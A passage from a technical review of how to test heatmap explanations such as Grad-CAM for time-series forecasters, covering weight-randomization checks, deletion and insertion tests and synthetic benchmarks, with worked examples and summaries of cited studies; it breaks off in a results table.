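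SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ stands for the average of a patch, σ² for its variance, σ_AB for the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ for small constants. The last layer of Inception v3 has only 8 × 8 positions, which software stretches over 299 × 299 pixels, and the patches were 5 × 5 pixels. In a stretched map, most patches of that size are nearly flat. Their variances and covariance are then close to zero, C₂ dominates the second factor, and that factor is close to 1 whatever the maps show. ReLU adds to the problem because it leaves parts of the map blank, and two blank patches have a similarity of exactly 1.

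If this explanation is right, the high similarity comes from stretching and blank areas, so it is not good evidence that Grad-CAM ignores the weights. In that case, anyone testing a forecaster should compare the maps before ReLU and before stretching.

### What a pass establishes

A heatmap that changes under randomization depends on the weights. It can depend on them in the wrong way. Take a forecaster with two hidden features and four time steps:

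A₁ = (3, 1, 0, 2)
A₂ = (0, 2, 4, 1)

The forecast is 4 times the last value of A₁, which is 8. The average gradients are 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, so Grad-CAM returns (3, 1, 0, 2). Now replace the last layer's weights with random ones whose averages are −0.5 and 1. Before ReLU, the new map is

−0.5 · (3, 1, 0, 2) + 1 · (0, 2, 4, 1) = (−1.5, 1.5, 4, 0)

This map ranks the four steps in the reverse order of the original, a rank correlation of −1, so Grad-CAM easily passes the test. But the original map was wrong, because step one has no effect on the forecast.

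The same happens at the last layer of iTransformer, where Grad-CAM's score for each variable is that variable's own forecast, apart from a constant and a scale factor. Randomizing the final layer's weights changes every forecast and therefore the whole map. Grad-CAM would pass the randomization test, although the map doesn't show which variables influenced the exchange rate. In trained image networks, Grad-CAM highlighted a strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had prevented from affecting the output.

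Passing the cascading test supports only the claim that a heatmap depends on what the model learned, but researchers sometimes conclude more. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a vision transformer with built-in heatmaps, and finds low similarity between the heatmaps before and after randomization. From this, it concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

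### Noise gets the best score

The test also rewards heatmaps that contain no information. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, proved this for structural similarity. Suppose a method ignores the network and fills each heatmap with fresh random numbers. The covariance σ_AB between the old and new maps is then zero on average, and the second factor of the formula shrinks to

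C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

which is close to zero when the maps vary a lot. Unless the maps tend to be opposites of each other, no method can do better. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for mean squared error.

This matters in practice because gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise. A method that passes noisy gradients on to the heatmap scores better on the randomization test than one that smooths them, even if both depend equally on the weights. When Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scored parts of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies, guided backpropagation was better than plain gradients at finding regions that mattered to the networks' outputs, although the randomization test ranks plain gradients higher.

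Grad-CAM averages out much of the noise in the gradients, but HiResCAM keeps it. HiResCAM's heatmaps would therefore probably change more after randomization than Grad-CAM's, partly because of this noise and not only because HiResCAM is more faithful, so the test is a poor way to choose between the two. Binder and colleagues recommend using it only to establish whether randomization has any effect, not to rank methods that pass.

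### Random upper layers leave part of the signal intact

A second criticism is that when only the upper layers are randomized, even a faithful heatmap can stay the same in places. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which are still trained, and g is the upper layers, which are now random. If φ does not respond to some part of the input, neither does the whole network, whatever g computes. A faithful heatmap must therefore leave that part blank both before and after randomization.

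Binder and colleagues demonstrated this on VGG-16. They kept the layers up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different random seeds, and computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back from the output, one layer at a time. All the heatmaps still highlighted the outlines of fish and fingers and showed the surface of a lake and the grass as irrelevant.

Large values in the last trained layer also tend to dominate the layers after it. Suppose a unit has two groups of inputs, equal in number, and every value in one group is at least ten times as large as every value in the other. Binder and colleagues proved that if the large values make a positive total contribution under random weights, the small values have at most about a 3% chance of outweighing it. In a forecaster, a spike that produces large hidden values would therefore often stay red in the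 heatmap after the upper layers are randomized.

Skip connections, which are the same as the residual connections in a transformer, preserve even more. Locally, one can approximate a network with such a connection as

f(x) ≈ A(x, θ) + B(x)

where θ stands for the randomized weights. The connection carries B past them unchanged, so a faithful heatmap must keep B's share. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the end of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the originals. The heatmaps barely changed either, and that was the right result because the network itself had barely changed.

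Transformer forecasters have such connections in every block, so the same applies to them. Many also add the input window's average back to the forecast at the end. This average is the same in a trained PatchTST and in one with random weights, so a method that faithfully explained the whole forecast would have to show it in both cases, but Grad-CAM's heatmap never includes it.

### The result depends on the task and the data

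Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that heatmaps for a trained network and a random one can be similar because of the task rather than the heatmap method. An MNIST image is empty except for its digit, so a correct heatmap for the trained network highlights the digit, and a correct heatmap for the random network might too.

They therefore designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle beside the digit and trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit. They also put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained ResNet-18 to classify only the one from a chosen group of classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy.

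Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its heatmaps for the trained network highlighted the object that determined the label, whereas its heatmaps for the random networks covered both objects. Yona and Greenfeld tested only guided backpropagation and plain gradients, and they judged example heatmaps by eye. Their results still undermine the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. They also imply that Grad-CAM, which passed on ImageNet and MNIST, might fail on other tasks.

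The corresponding case in forecasting is a window that is flat except for one spike. If the forecaster has learned to respond to spikes, a correct heatmap marks the spike. A random network's hidden values are probably also largest there, so its heatmap may mark the same step. Grad-CAM would fail the test on this window even though the original heatmap was right. A better test uses windows with several events, only some of which matter for the forecast.

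The test's results also depend on the kind of data. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, applied the cascading test to an Inception image model and to BERT, a transformer they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used integrated gradients with and without the final step of multiplying the gradients by the input. On images, the version with this step kept about twice as much structural similarity after randomization as the version without it, because the multiplication copies the image's own shapes into the heatmap. On text, the similarity fell to around zero in both versions.

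They attribute the difference to how they scored each word. BERT represents a word as a long vector, and they added up the scores of its entries. Positive and negative scores mostly canceled, so little of the input's own pattern remained.

Grad-CAM has a similar multiplication, but by the feature maps, and it also sums over many hidden features. Whether a forecaster's heatmap resembles the image case or the text case depends on those features. If many of them follow the same spike, it will appear in the heatmap whatever the weights are, but it may cancel if the features are varied and have mixed signs. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise comparing heatmaps with and without the multiplier, which is also easy to do for Grad-CAM.

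### Repaired versions of the weight test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) made three changes to the weight test to answer Binder and colleagues' objections.

They randomized the layers from the input upward so that trained lower layers could not pass on their signal. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, accuracy fell to chance after they randomized one layer, whether they started at the input or the output, but the heatmaps changed faster when they started at the input.

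They smoothed each heatmap by averaging it over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, to reduce how much a method gained from noisy gradients. Plain gradients and related methods lost the most from this smoothing. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

**Entropy.** They replaced the similarity measure with a comparison of complexity. This version sorts the scores of a heatmap into 100 bins by size and computes the entropy

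ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase in ξ from the trained network to a fully random one. They expect a faithful heatmap to become more disordered when the network does.

The entropy version takes little compute because it needs only two heatmaps, but it doesn't depend on which time step each score belongs to. Suppose a trained forecaster's map is (0, 0, 0, 8). Three of the four scores share a bin, so the entropy is 0.56. If the map becomes (3, 1, 0, 2) after randomization, every score has its own bin and the entropy rises to 1.39, an increase of 147%. But if the map becomes (8, 0, 0, 0), the entropy stays at 0.56, even though the only nonzero score has moved from the latest time step to the oldest.

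Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, including Grad-CAM, on four combinations of network and dataset, and added a control that assigned random scores. All ten methods' heatmaps changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomized, so all ten would pass a yes-or-no test. None did well in absolute terms, and no method was best in every setting. Guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the original result. In some settings, Grad-CAM and two other methods scored slightly below the random control.

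They also measured how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give the same result when its inputs or the network change slightly and a different one when they change a lot. The versions of the test scored between 0.52 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. In all 16 comparisons, at least one of the repaired versions scored higher than the original, but often only slightly. Even a repaired test therefore provides weak evidence for preferring one heatmap method to another.

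### Tests on time-series classifiers

Grad-CAM has had much less testing on time series. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) included Grad-CAM among nine methods and ran the cascading test on a fully convolutional network and a temporal convolutional network, using six classification datasets. Their score is the structural similarity between the original and randomized maps, averaged over all stages and multiplied by −1, so a higher score means more change.

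Plain gradients, integrated gradients and two methods that change the input (LIME and Kernel SHAP) consistently scored high. Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation often produced similar heatmaps even when the weights were random, which agrees with the image results for the two guided methods. Löffler and colleagues put Grad-CAM in neither group and show its scores only in plots, so it is unclear from their study whether Grad-CAM passes on these classifiers.

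Löffler and colleagues noticed that random heatmaps also scored high on a network for the FordB dataset, as Binder and colleagues' theorem predicts, but left the explanation to future work. They excluded MLPs and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) from their classification experiments because the heatmaps for these networks were noisy or almost blank in early trials. Gradient-based heatmaps may have the same problem on MLP forecasters.

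Two other studies of time-series classifiers did not test Grad-CAM. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) adapted the image network AlexNet to time series and randomized both weights and labels. They considered only methods that don't require the user to choose an internal layer, which excludes Grad-CAM. In *TimeREISE*, Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022) checked a new method that hides random parts of the input, but they used only one series of pen movements. They argue that such a method must depend on the weights because it uses only the network's outputs.

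### A procedure for forecasters

No study appears to have run either test on Grad-CAM maps of a transformer or MLP forecaster. The weight test would be easy to run because it needs no training. A full cascade on the five-layer TSMixer in the exchange-rate study would require five more heatmaps per window. The procedure below adapts both tests to forecasters and takes account of the criticisms.

A randomization test should use one layer and one forecast value, chosen at the start, and compare the scores from before ReLU, stretching and normalization. It should cover many windows, because short maps can look similar by chance. The rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of ten variables has a standard deviation of 0.33, so a single value of 0.4 is weak evidence that two maps are related. For 42 unrelated patch scores the standard deviation is 0.16, and for real patches it is larger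 because neighboring scores tend to be alike.

This test replaces the model's weights layer by layer, starting at the output. It should include the learned values in normalization layers and repeat the whole cascade with several random seeds. The results should record when the randomization reaches the layer chosen for Grad-CAM, because until then the feature map is the same as in the trained model and only Grad-CAM's weights for the hidden features change. The table shows this for a PatchTST whose heatmap comes from the last block.

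| Random layers | Feature map | Grad-CAM's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Final linear layer | Unchanged | New |
| Final linear layer and last block | Partly new | New |
| First layer only | New | Unchanged |
| All layers | New | New |

The second row is marked "partly new" because the residual connections carry the old tokens past the random layers. In the third row, Grad-CAM's weights stay the same because they depend only on the final linear layer and the scale of the window. Randomizing from the input up as well therefore helps separate the heatmap's two components.

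In some designs, randomizing the final layer, which is the first stage of the cascade, can hardly change the heatmap. If the user treats every cell of an alternating TSMixer's table as a position, Grad-CAM has a single weight, and only the sign of that weight affects the normalized heatmap. The heatmap therefore stays identical to the original unless the random final layer flips the sign.

**Compare with the plain activation map.** This map shows how strongly the hidden features respond at each position, without any gradients:

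‖A(t)‖ = √(Σₖ Aₖ(t)²)

It is the right standard because Grad-CAM turns into it, on average, when the upper layers are random. Suppose that one linear layer follows the feature maps and that its new weights are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Grad-CAM's weight for each hidden feature is the average of P such draws, so its standard deviation is τ/√P. Before ReLU, the score at position t is then normal with mean zero and standard deviation (τ/√P) · ‖A(t)‖. ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which leaves an average of

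E[G(t)] = (1/√(2π)) · (τ/√P) · ‖A(t)‖

Only ‖A(t)‖ differs between positions. For the forecaster with the features (3, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 4, 1), the activation map ‖A(t)‖ is (3, 2.2, 4, 2.2), and the average of many random Grad-CAM maps has the same shape. If the trained forecaster's heatmap also closely matches its activation map, the gradients have added little, and the heatmap mostly shows where the hidden features are large, which can simply be where the series is unusual.

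**Noise and a second trained model are useful comparisons.** Random scores put through the same test will show almost no similarity from one stage to the next, so lower similarity is not always better. For a fair comparison, the noise should be drawn at the resolution of the feature map, before any stretching. It also helps to train the same forecaster again from a different starting point. If the heatmaps of two equally accurate models differ as much as those of a trained and a random model, a large change under randomization is not evidence that the heatmap shows what the model has learned about the series.

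Forecast error can be a misleading check on whether randomization has changed the forecaster. N-Linear adds the latest value back to its output, so if its random weights are small, it makes nearly the no-change forecast. On exchange rates, its error might hardly rise, or even fall. It is safer to compare the original and randomized networks' outputs before the model adds the latest value or the window's average.

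One test is to retrain the forecaster on shuffled targets. A forecaster's target, the counterpart of a label, is the stretch of future values that follows a window. The test pairs each whole stretch with a randomly chosen window and trains a new model on the mismatched pairs. For models such as PatchTST, which remove the window's average and scale, each stretch needs to be expressed relative to its own window before the shuffle. Otherwise the new model would have to predict the level of one period from a window whose level has been removed.

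The result is harder to interpret than with images, because a forecaster may fail to memorize the shuffled pairs. Two windows that start one day apart share all but one of their time steps, yet after shuffling they have unrelated futures. A model that cannot memorize them reduces its squared error most by always predicting the average future. Its forecast then hardly depends on the window, so all the gradients are close to zero and the heatmap is nearly blank. Normalizing would make these tiny scores look like a real pattern. The test results should therefore include the training error and the size of the scores before normalization, along with the similarity to the original heatmap.

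## Removing inputs and planting known answers

A randomization test shows whether a heatmap depends on what the network learned, but not whether the red inputs drive the forecast. To check that, researchers can remove the red inputs and see whether the forecast changes more than when they remove other inputs. They can also train a model on artificial data in which they choose which inputs carry information, then see whether the heatmap highlights those inputs.

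### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test on a forecaster has four steps:

1. Choose the forecast value that the heatmap explains, and rank the inputs by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked input with a neutral value, run the forecaster again and record how far the forecast has moved.
3. Replace the next input as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the recorded changes. A high average means that influential inputs are near the top.

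An insertion test starts from a window of neutral values, restores the inputs from the highest-ranked down, and records how quickly the forecast returns to its original value.

The average is hard to interpret without a comparison. For example, a forecaster that computes ŷ = x₂ + 4x₄ from four time steps forecasts 9 for the window (3, 1, 0, 2). If the window is the only feature map, the average gradient is 1.25, so Grad-CAM returns (3.75, 1.25, 0, 2.5) and ranks step one highest, although step one has no effect on the forecast. The table uses zero as the neutral value and shows how far the forecast has moved after each replacement.

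| Order of replacement | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions (4, 2, 1, 3) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.75 |
| Latest first (4, 3, 2, 1) | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Grad-CAM (1, 4, 2, 3) | 0 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Random, on average | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 9 | 5.6 |

Grad-CAM beats the random order here despite its mistake, but it loses to the latest-first order, which needs no heatmap. A heatmap that beats only the random order may show nothing more than that recent values matter, so a test on a forecaster needs both comparisons.

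Few studies include the latest-first order. Li and colleagues tested NVExplain without it, yet concluded that the lags NVExplain identifies "causally impact predictions". The latest-first order is not always hard to beat, though. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent preference for recent steps across types of forecaster, and most of their importance profiles over time were nearly flat. For an LSTM on weather data from Jena, the average position of importance in a 24-step window was 12.5, compared with 11.5 if all steps were equally important.

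Some studies compare the ranking with its own reverse. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) does this for time-series classifiers. It takes the class probability after replacing the least relevant steps first, subtracts the probability after replacing the most relevant steps first, and averages the difference over all steps. A positive result counts as a success. This test is so lenient that the faulty map for the forecaster above passes it. Replacing steps in Grad-CAM's order moves the forecast by 6.5 on average, compared with 4.75 in the reverse order.

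Grad-CAM's ReLU step sets every negative score to zero, so all the time steps with negative scores tie for last place, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties. If it puts later steps first, the map's result partly reflects the latest-first rule rather than Grad-CAM's scores.

Deletion and insertion can also disagree in nonlinear models. Suppose the forecast is the larger of two inputs and both equal 5. Deleting one doesn't change the forecast, but restoring one to an empty window recovers it fully.

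### What to put in place of a removed input

A forecasting model needs a number in every cell of its input window, so removing an input means replacing it with another number. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand, and its forecast rises by 1 when demand at 18:00 yesterday rises by 1. That demand was 2.0 in z-scored units.

| Replacement | New value | Change in forecast | What the change measures |
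|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole dataset | 0 | 2.0 | effect of demand being above its long-run average |
| Average of the window | 0.5 | 1.5 | effect of demand being above this week's average |
| Usual value at 18:00 | 1.8 | 0.2 | effect of demand being unusual for the hour |

The input appears either very important or nearly irrelevant, depending on what replaces it. None of the three replacements is wrong, but a heatmap can pass the test with one and fail with another. Random values are a fourth option that avoids choosing one special value, but each draw gives a different result, so the test has to average over several draws.

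*Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) compared replacing input values with the global mean and with the local mean, using two neural networks and a tree-based model on electricity and retail sales data. The global mean worked better on both datasets. One likely reason is that values in a calm window are already close to their local mean, so replacing them barely changes the input.

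Zero is the most common replacement value because it equals the average in z-scored data. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (2026), which includes Grad-CAM, uses zeros in both the explanation methods and the evaluation so that a missing input means the same thing in each. However, this may favor methods that compute their scores by replacing inputs with zeros, because the evaluation repeats their calculation.

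The replacement also determines the forecast at the end of the test, when no original input remains. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) warns that a classifier's biases may affect what a replacement does. For example, if a classifier assigns an all-zero series to class A, replacing the evidence for class A with zeros may change its output little. Similarly, a forecaster that receives only average values will often predict a value near the average. If the original forecast was also near the average, because some inputs raised it and others lowered it, the forecast will barely change when all the inputs are replaced.

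### Windows unlike any in the training data

Replacing single values creates windows the forecaster has never seen. Suppose an exchange rate has stayed between 7.10 and 7.12 for a month, but its average over the whole sample is 6.8. Replacing one day's value with the average creates a sudden fall of more than 4% and an equally sudden recovery. A forecaster that responds to jumps may change its forecast a lot, whichever day the test replaces. The change then reflects the artificial jump rather than the information in the original value.

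In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) review a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain), which also deletes the top-ranked inputs from the training data and trains a new model on data with these gaps. They object that the new model may rely on different inputs from the original, so the result describes the information in the dataset more than the original model's behavior. They instead corrupt random parts of the training examples, so that the network has already been trained on such inputs before the test. This lets them test and explain the same model, but the method cannot be used to check a forecaster that was trained without corrupted examples.

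Many forecasters also normalize each window, which complicates the deletion test. Suppose a forecaster has the form ŷ = μ + σ · f(z), as PatchTST does, where μ and σ are the window's mean and standard deviation and z is the normalized window. If the inner network f always outputs zero, the forecast is just the mean. For the window (6, 7, 8, 11), the forecast is 8, and replacing the last value with 7 lowers it to 7. The deletion test correctly shows that the last step affects the forecast, but a Grad-CAM map of f is blank because the mean is added outside f. To check only what the map covers, a tester should keep μ and σ at their original values. Replacing the last step then changes nothing, which agrees with the blank map. The tester should let μ and σ change if the question is whether the map explains the whole forecast.

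### Artificial data with known informative cells

With artificial data, researchers know the process that produced every value, so they can choose the right replacement for a removed input. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) used this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, an early large test of heatmaps on time series, though for classification rather than forecasting. They generated 70 datasets in which each example is a table of 50 variables by 50 time steps, filled by one of seven random processes, such as plain noise or an autoregressive series. In the basic version, they added 1 to a chosen block of cells for the positive class and subtracted 1 for the negative class. Only those cells carry information about the class. The block could stay in the middle, move between examples, or shrink to a few time steps or a few variables.

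The researchers trained two kinds of LSTM, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and reported results for models with more than 95% accuracy. They tested ten explanation methods, which did not include Grad-CAM: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, two versions of SHAP, Shapley value sampling, and three methods that replace or shuffle inputs.

For each heatmap, they replaced the highest-scored cells with fresh draws from the original random process and measured how much accuracy fell. They also calculated precision, the share of highlighted cells that were informative, and recall, the share of informative cells that were highlighted, weighting both by score.

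The maps often found the right time steps but highlighted almost every variable within them, so recall across variables was very high and precision was very low. In many cases they did little better than random scores, and for the LSTM the deletion curves showed no clear difference from random. The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of explanation method did.

In most cases, the methods whose deletions reduced accuracy fastest had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep deletion curve did not mean that a method had found the planted cells.

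Ismail and colleagues got better maps by changing how they fed data to the network. When they gave the whole table to an ordinary convolutional network as an image, the maps separated informative variables from uninformative ones. Reshaping the table into a single long series had a similar effect in the temporal convolutional network. They do not recommend this in general, because it can reduce accuracy. They call the mathematical cause of the original failure an open question.

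Turbé and colleagues question the standard, which assumes that a network uses all the planted information and nothing else. A network may need only part of that information. A short calculation supports them. With plain noise, the two classes differ by two standard deviations in every informative cell, so the average of three such cells identifies the class about 96% of the time. The larger blocks contain more than 875 cells, so a network could exceed 95% accuracy while using almost none of them. A faithful heatmap would then leave most of the block blank. The objection weakens the recall figures more than the precision figures, because cells that contain only noise don't help a network identify the class.

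Blocking inputs, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did with images, avoids this objection because the correct score for a blocked input is zero, whatever the network has learned. PatchTST allows the same test without any added blocking, because it forecasts each variable without using the others.

### Scoring the time steps first

Because the maps were more accurate for time steps than for variables, Ismail and colleagues proposed temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which scores the two separately. It sets all variables at one time step to zero, recomputes the heatmap with any existing method, and adds up how much the scores changed. At time steps where this total exceeds a threshold, it does the same for each variable. Each cell's final score is its time score multiplied by its variable score.

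With plain gradients on the temporal convolutional network, TSR raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for a fixed block and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one. Both improved scores are still far below 1, the score of a perfect map.

TSR could in principle produce a score for each variable even from a standard Grad-CAM map with one score per time step, because it needs only the total change in the map. But those scores would show which variables change the heatmap, and a variable can do that without changing the forecast.

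*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) applies the idea to forecasters without this detour. It replaces inputs with random values and measures the change in the forecast directly, first for all variables at a time step and then for one variable at one time step, and multiplies the two changes. For 96 time steps and five variables, this takes 96 + 480 = 576 altered windows per forecast, far more computation than Grad-CAM needs.

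The multiplication can distort the ranking. Suppose replacing variable *b* moves the forecast by 1 at step one and by 3 at step two. Replacing all variables moves it by 10 at step one, mostly because of another variable, and by 3 at step two. The products for *b* are 1 · 10 = 10 and 3 · 3 = 9, so step one ranks higher even though *b* matters three times as much at step two.

Islam and Fox compared WinTSR with ten other methods, not including Grad-CAM, on five models: DLinear, the convolutional MICN, the recurrent SegRNN, iTransformer, and CALF, which builds on a language model. Two of the three tasks were to forecast electricity use and road traffic for the next 24 hours from the previous 96. They replaced the 5% to 15% of inputs that each method ranked most important with random normal values and measured how far the forecast moved, a score they call comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures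 how far the forecast moves when all the other inputs are replaced instead, so lower is better. The table shows some results for iTransformer, the most accurate of the five models.

| Method | Electricity: comprehensiveness | Electricity: sufficiency | Traffic: comprehensiveness | Traffic: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinTSR | 12.7 | 14.5 | 10.8 | 21.3 |
| Replacing one input at a time | 10.7 | 16.3 | 9.3 | 22.8 |
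| TSR with integrated gradients | 7.7 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.1 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 24.8 |

WinTSR had the best average rank on both forecasting datasets, partly because the test, like WinTSR itself, replaces inputs with random normal values and measures how much the forecast changes. The results include no baseline that orders inputs randomly or latest first, so they compare the methods only with one another.

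Integrated gradients had the highest comprehensiveness of all 11 methods on iTransformer for both datasets, but the worst sufficiency on electricity. A study that reported only one of these measures could have ranked it first or last. On traffic, even with WinTSR's ranking, replacing the inputs outside the top group changed the forecasts about twice as much as replacing the top group, so much of the influence lay outside the cells that a heatmap would show in red.

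### An exact explanation with a low score

If influence is spread over the whole window, even a correct explanation does poorly on such tests. Results from July 2026 by Zheng and colleagues show this. Their forecaster, IB-Forecast, uses an information bottleneck, which limits how much of the window can reach the forecast. It normalizes each variable, subtracts a learned daily or weekly cycle and cuts the remainder into patches. A small transformer then opens or closes a gate for each patch, and the open gates serve as the explanation. The model computes the forecast from the open patches and treats the closed ones as having followed the usual cycle.

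The test by Zheng and colleagues addresses several of the problems above. It keeps each window's mean and standard deviation fixed. For IB-Forecast, it replaces deleted values with the usual cycle at the window's own level, so the altered windows stay realistic. Every method may select only as many inputs as IB-Forecast opened, which was 13.9% on ETTh1, 16.8% on ETTm1 and 20.4% on weather data. Zheng and colleagues divide comprehensiveness and sufficiency by how far the forecast moves when every input is replaced, then subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness. The table gives these scores for 1,024 windows per dataset at a horizon of 96 steps.

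| Explanation | Forecaster explained | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own gates | IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Replacing one patch at a time | IB-Forecast | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients | IB-Forecast | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| Random scores | IB-Forecast | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
| Exact linear weights | DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| Built-in explanation | Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

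DLinear's explanation is exact because it comes directly from the model's weights, yet it scores only 0.387 on ETTh1. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to influence spread across the window. For example, if ten inputs contribute equally to a forecast, an exact explanation might be allowed to select only two. Replacing those two removes 20% of the forecast, and keeping only those two loses 80%. The score is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, about the same as random importance scores receive in the table.

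A low score can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the forecaster relies slightly on each of many inputs. The scores are useful for comparing explanations of one forecaster, but not of different forecasters. To judge a Grad-CAM map, it helps to compare its score with those of other input rankings for the same forecaster, such as one made by replacing each input separately.

The gates also lead partly because IB-Forecast learned to work with a few open patches and defines a missing input the same way the test does. In a variant with no limit on the number of open gates, every gate opened and the score rose to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues dismiss that result as vacuous because the explanation excludes nothing. The tests did not include Grad-CAM or a latest-first order.

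### Thirty series out of 174,685

A deletion test can also support a claim about the average case without supporting any single heatmap. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) trained a convolutional network on grocery sales from 174,685 store-product combinations. The network predicts 16 days of sales from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. Kechyn then drew 30 series at random and compared deleting and inserting inputs in order of attributed importance with doing so in random order.

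The attributions did better than a random order in both tests. The average gap between the curves was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, and both were statistically significant. But the gaps varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If they follow a roughly normal distribution, the random order would do at least as well for about 18% of series in the deletion test and 27% in the insertion test. Kechyn acknowledges that individual series can differ substantially from the average. The study also didn't compare the attributions with an order that starts from the latest inputs, so the gaps may partly reflect the importance of recent sales.

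It is also unclear which attributions passed the test. Kechyn's proposed method reveals whole groups of inputs, such as the recent trend or promotions, in a fixed order and records how the forecast changes after each. But the test ranks single positions, and its results depend on the random background sample used by SHAP, another method in the study. The test therefore seems to support the SHAP scores, which Kechyn criticizes elsewhere for giving promotions almost no credit when a product is nearly always on promotion.

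Kechyn did not try Grad-CAM, although it suits this forecaster unusually well. The network averages its final features over time and passes them to a linear layer, so before ReLU, Grad-CAM would be exact at the last feature map. But the filters in its eight layers reach progressively further back, so the last position depends on the entire 90-day window, and even an exact score for that position would not measure the importance of a single day.

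### Grad-CAM on photographs and jet engines

Grad-CAM has done well in deletion and insertion tests on image classifiers. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) replaced pixels in 200 test images with blurred ones, in Grad-CAM's order. The area under the curve of the predicted class's probability was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order. Restoring pixels gave 0.888, compared with 0.605 for a random order. The margin was much smaller in *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of plant diseases. On insertion, Grad-CAM scored 0.932, its variant Grad-CAM++ scored 0.925, and the random order scored 0.902. A leaf fills most of such an image, so almost any part of the image helps the classifier. A forecaster that draws on its whole input window is more like the plant disease classifier than the sign language one.

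Among tests on time series, the closest to forecasting is a comparison by Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023) in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*. They explained a convolutional network that estimates a jet engine's remaining life from 20 series of 160 time steps, produced by a NASA simulation. The network outputs a single number, so there is no forecast horizon to choose. They compared Grad-CAM with LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation on 256 windows and eight measures, and concluded that Grad-CAM was the most effective because it had the highest value on five.

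The researchers used a modified version of Grad-CAM. Each weight adds two terms to the usual average gradient over the whole feature map: an average over time alone, multiplied by β, and an average over the series alone, multiplied by σ. They tried β and σ values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, as well as every convolutional layer, and got the best result with β = 0.9, σ = 0 and the second layer. As the formula is written, the β term gives each input series its own weight, so this version loses less information than standard Grad-CAM. They don't mention using separate windows to choose the settings, so the reported scores may be somewhat inflated.

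The five wins are weaker evidence than they seem:

- On two measures, Grad-CAM ties with other methods at the maximum of 1. They check that identical windows get identical heatmaps and that different windows get different ones.
- A third, stability, checks that similar windows get similar heatmaps. A map can do this and still be wrong.
- The fourth, coherence, is the change in prediction error after removing the *unimportant* inputs. A good heatmap should make this change small, but the study counts the highest value as the best.
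- The fifth, congruency, is the standard deviation of coherence, so the highest value means the least consistent result.

Selectivity is the measure that corresponds to a deletion test. It removes inputs in groups of ten, starting with the most important, and tracks how much the prediction error grows. With zero as the replacement value, Grad-CAM scored 0.741, well above layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.599 and plain gradients at 0.450. The results for LIME and SHAP depended heavily on the replacement value.

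| Method | Zero | One | Segment mean | Normal noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.835 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 0.582 | 0.560 |
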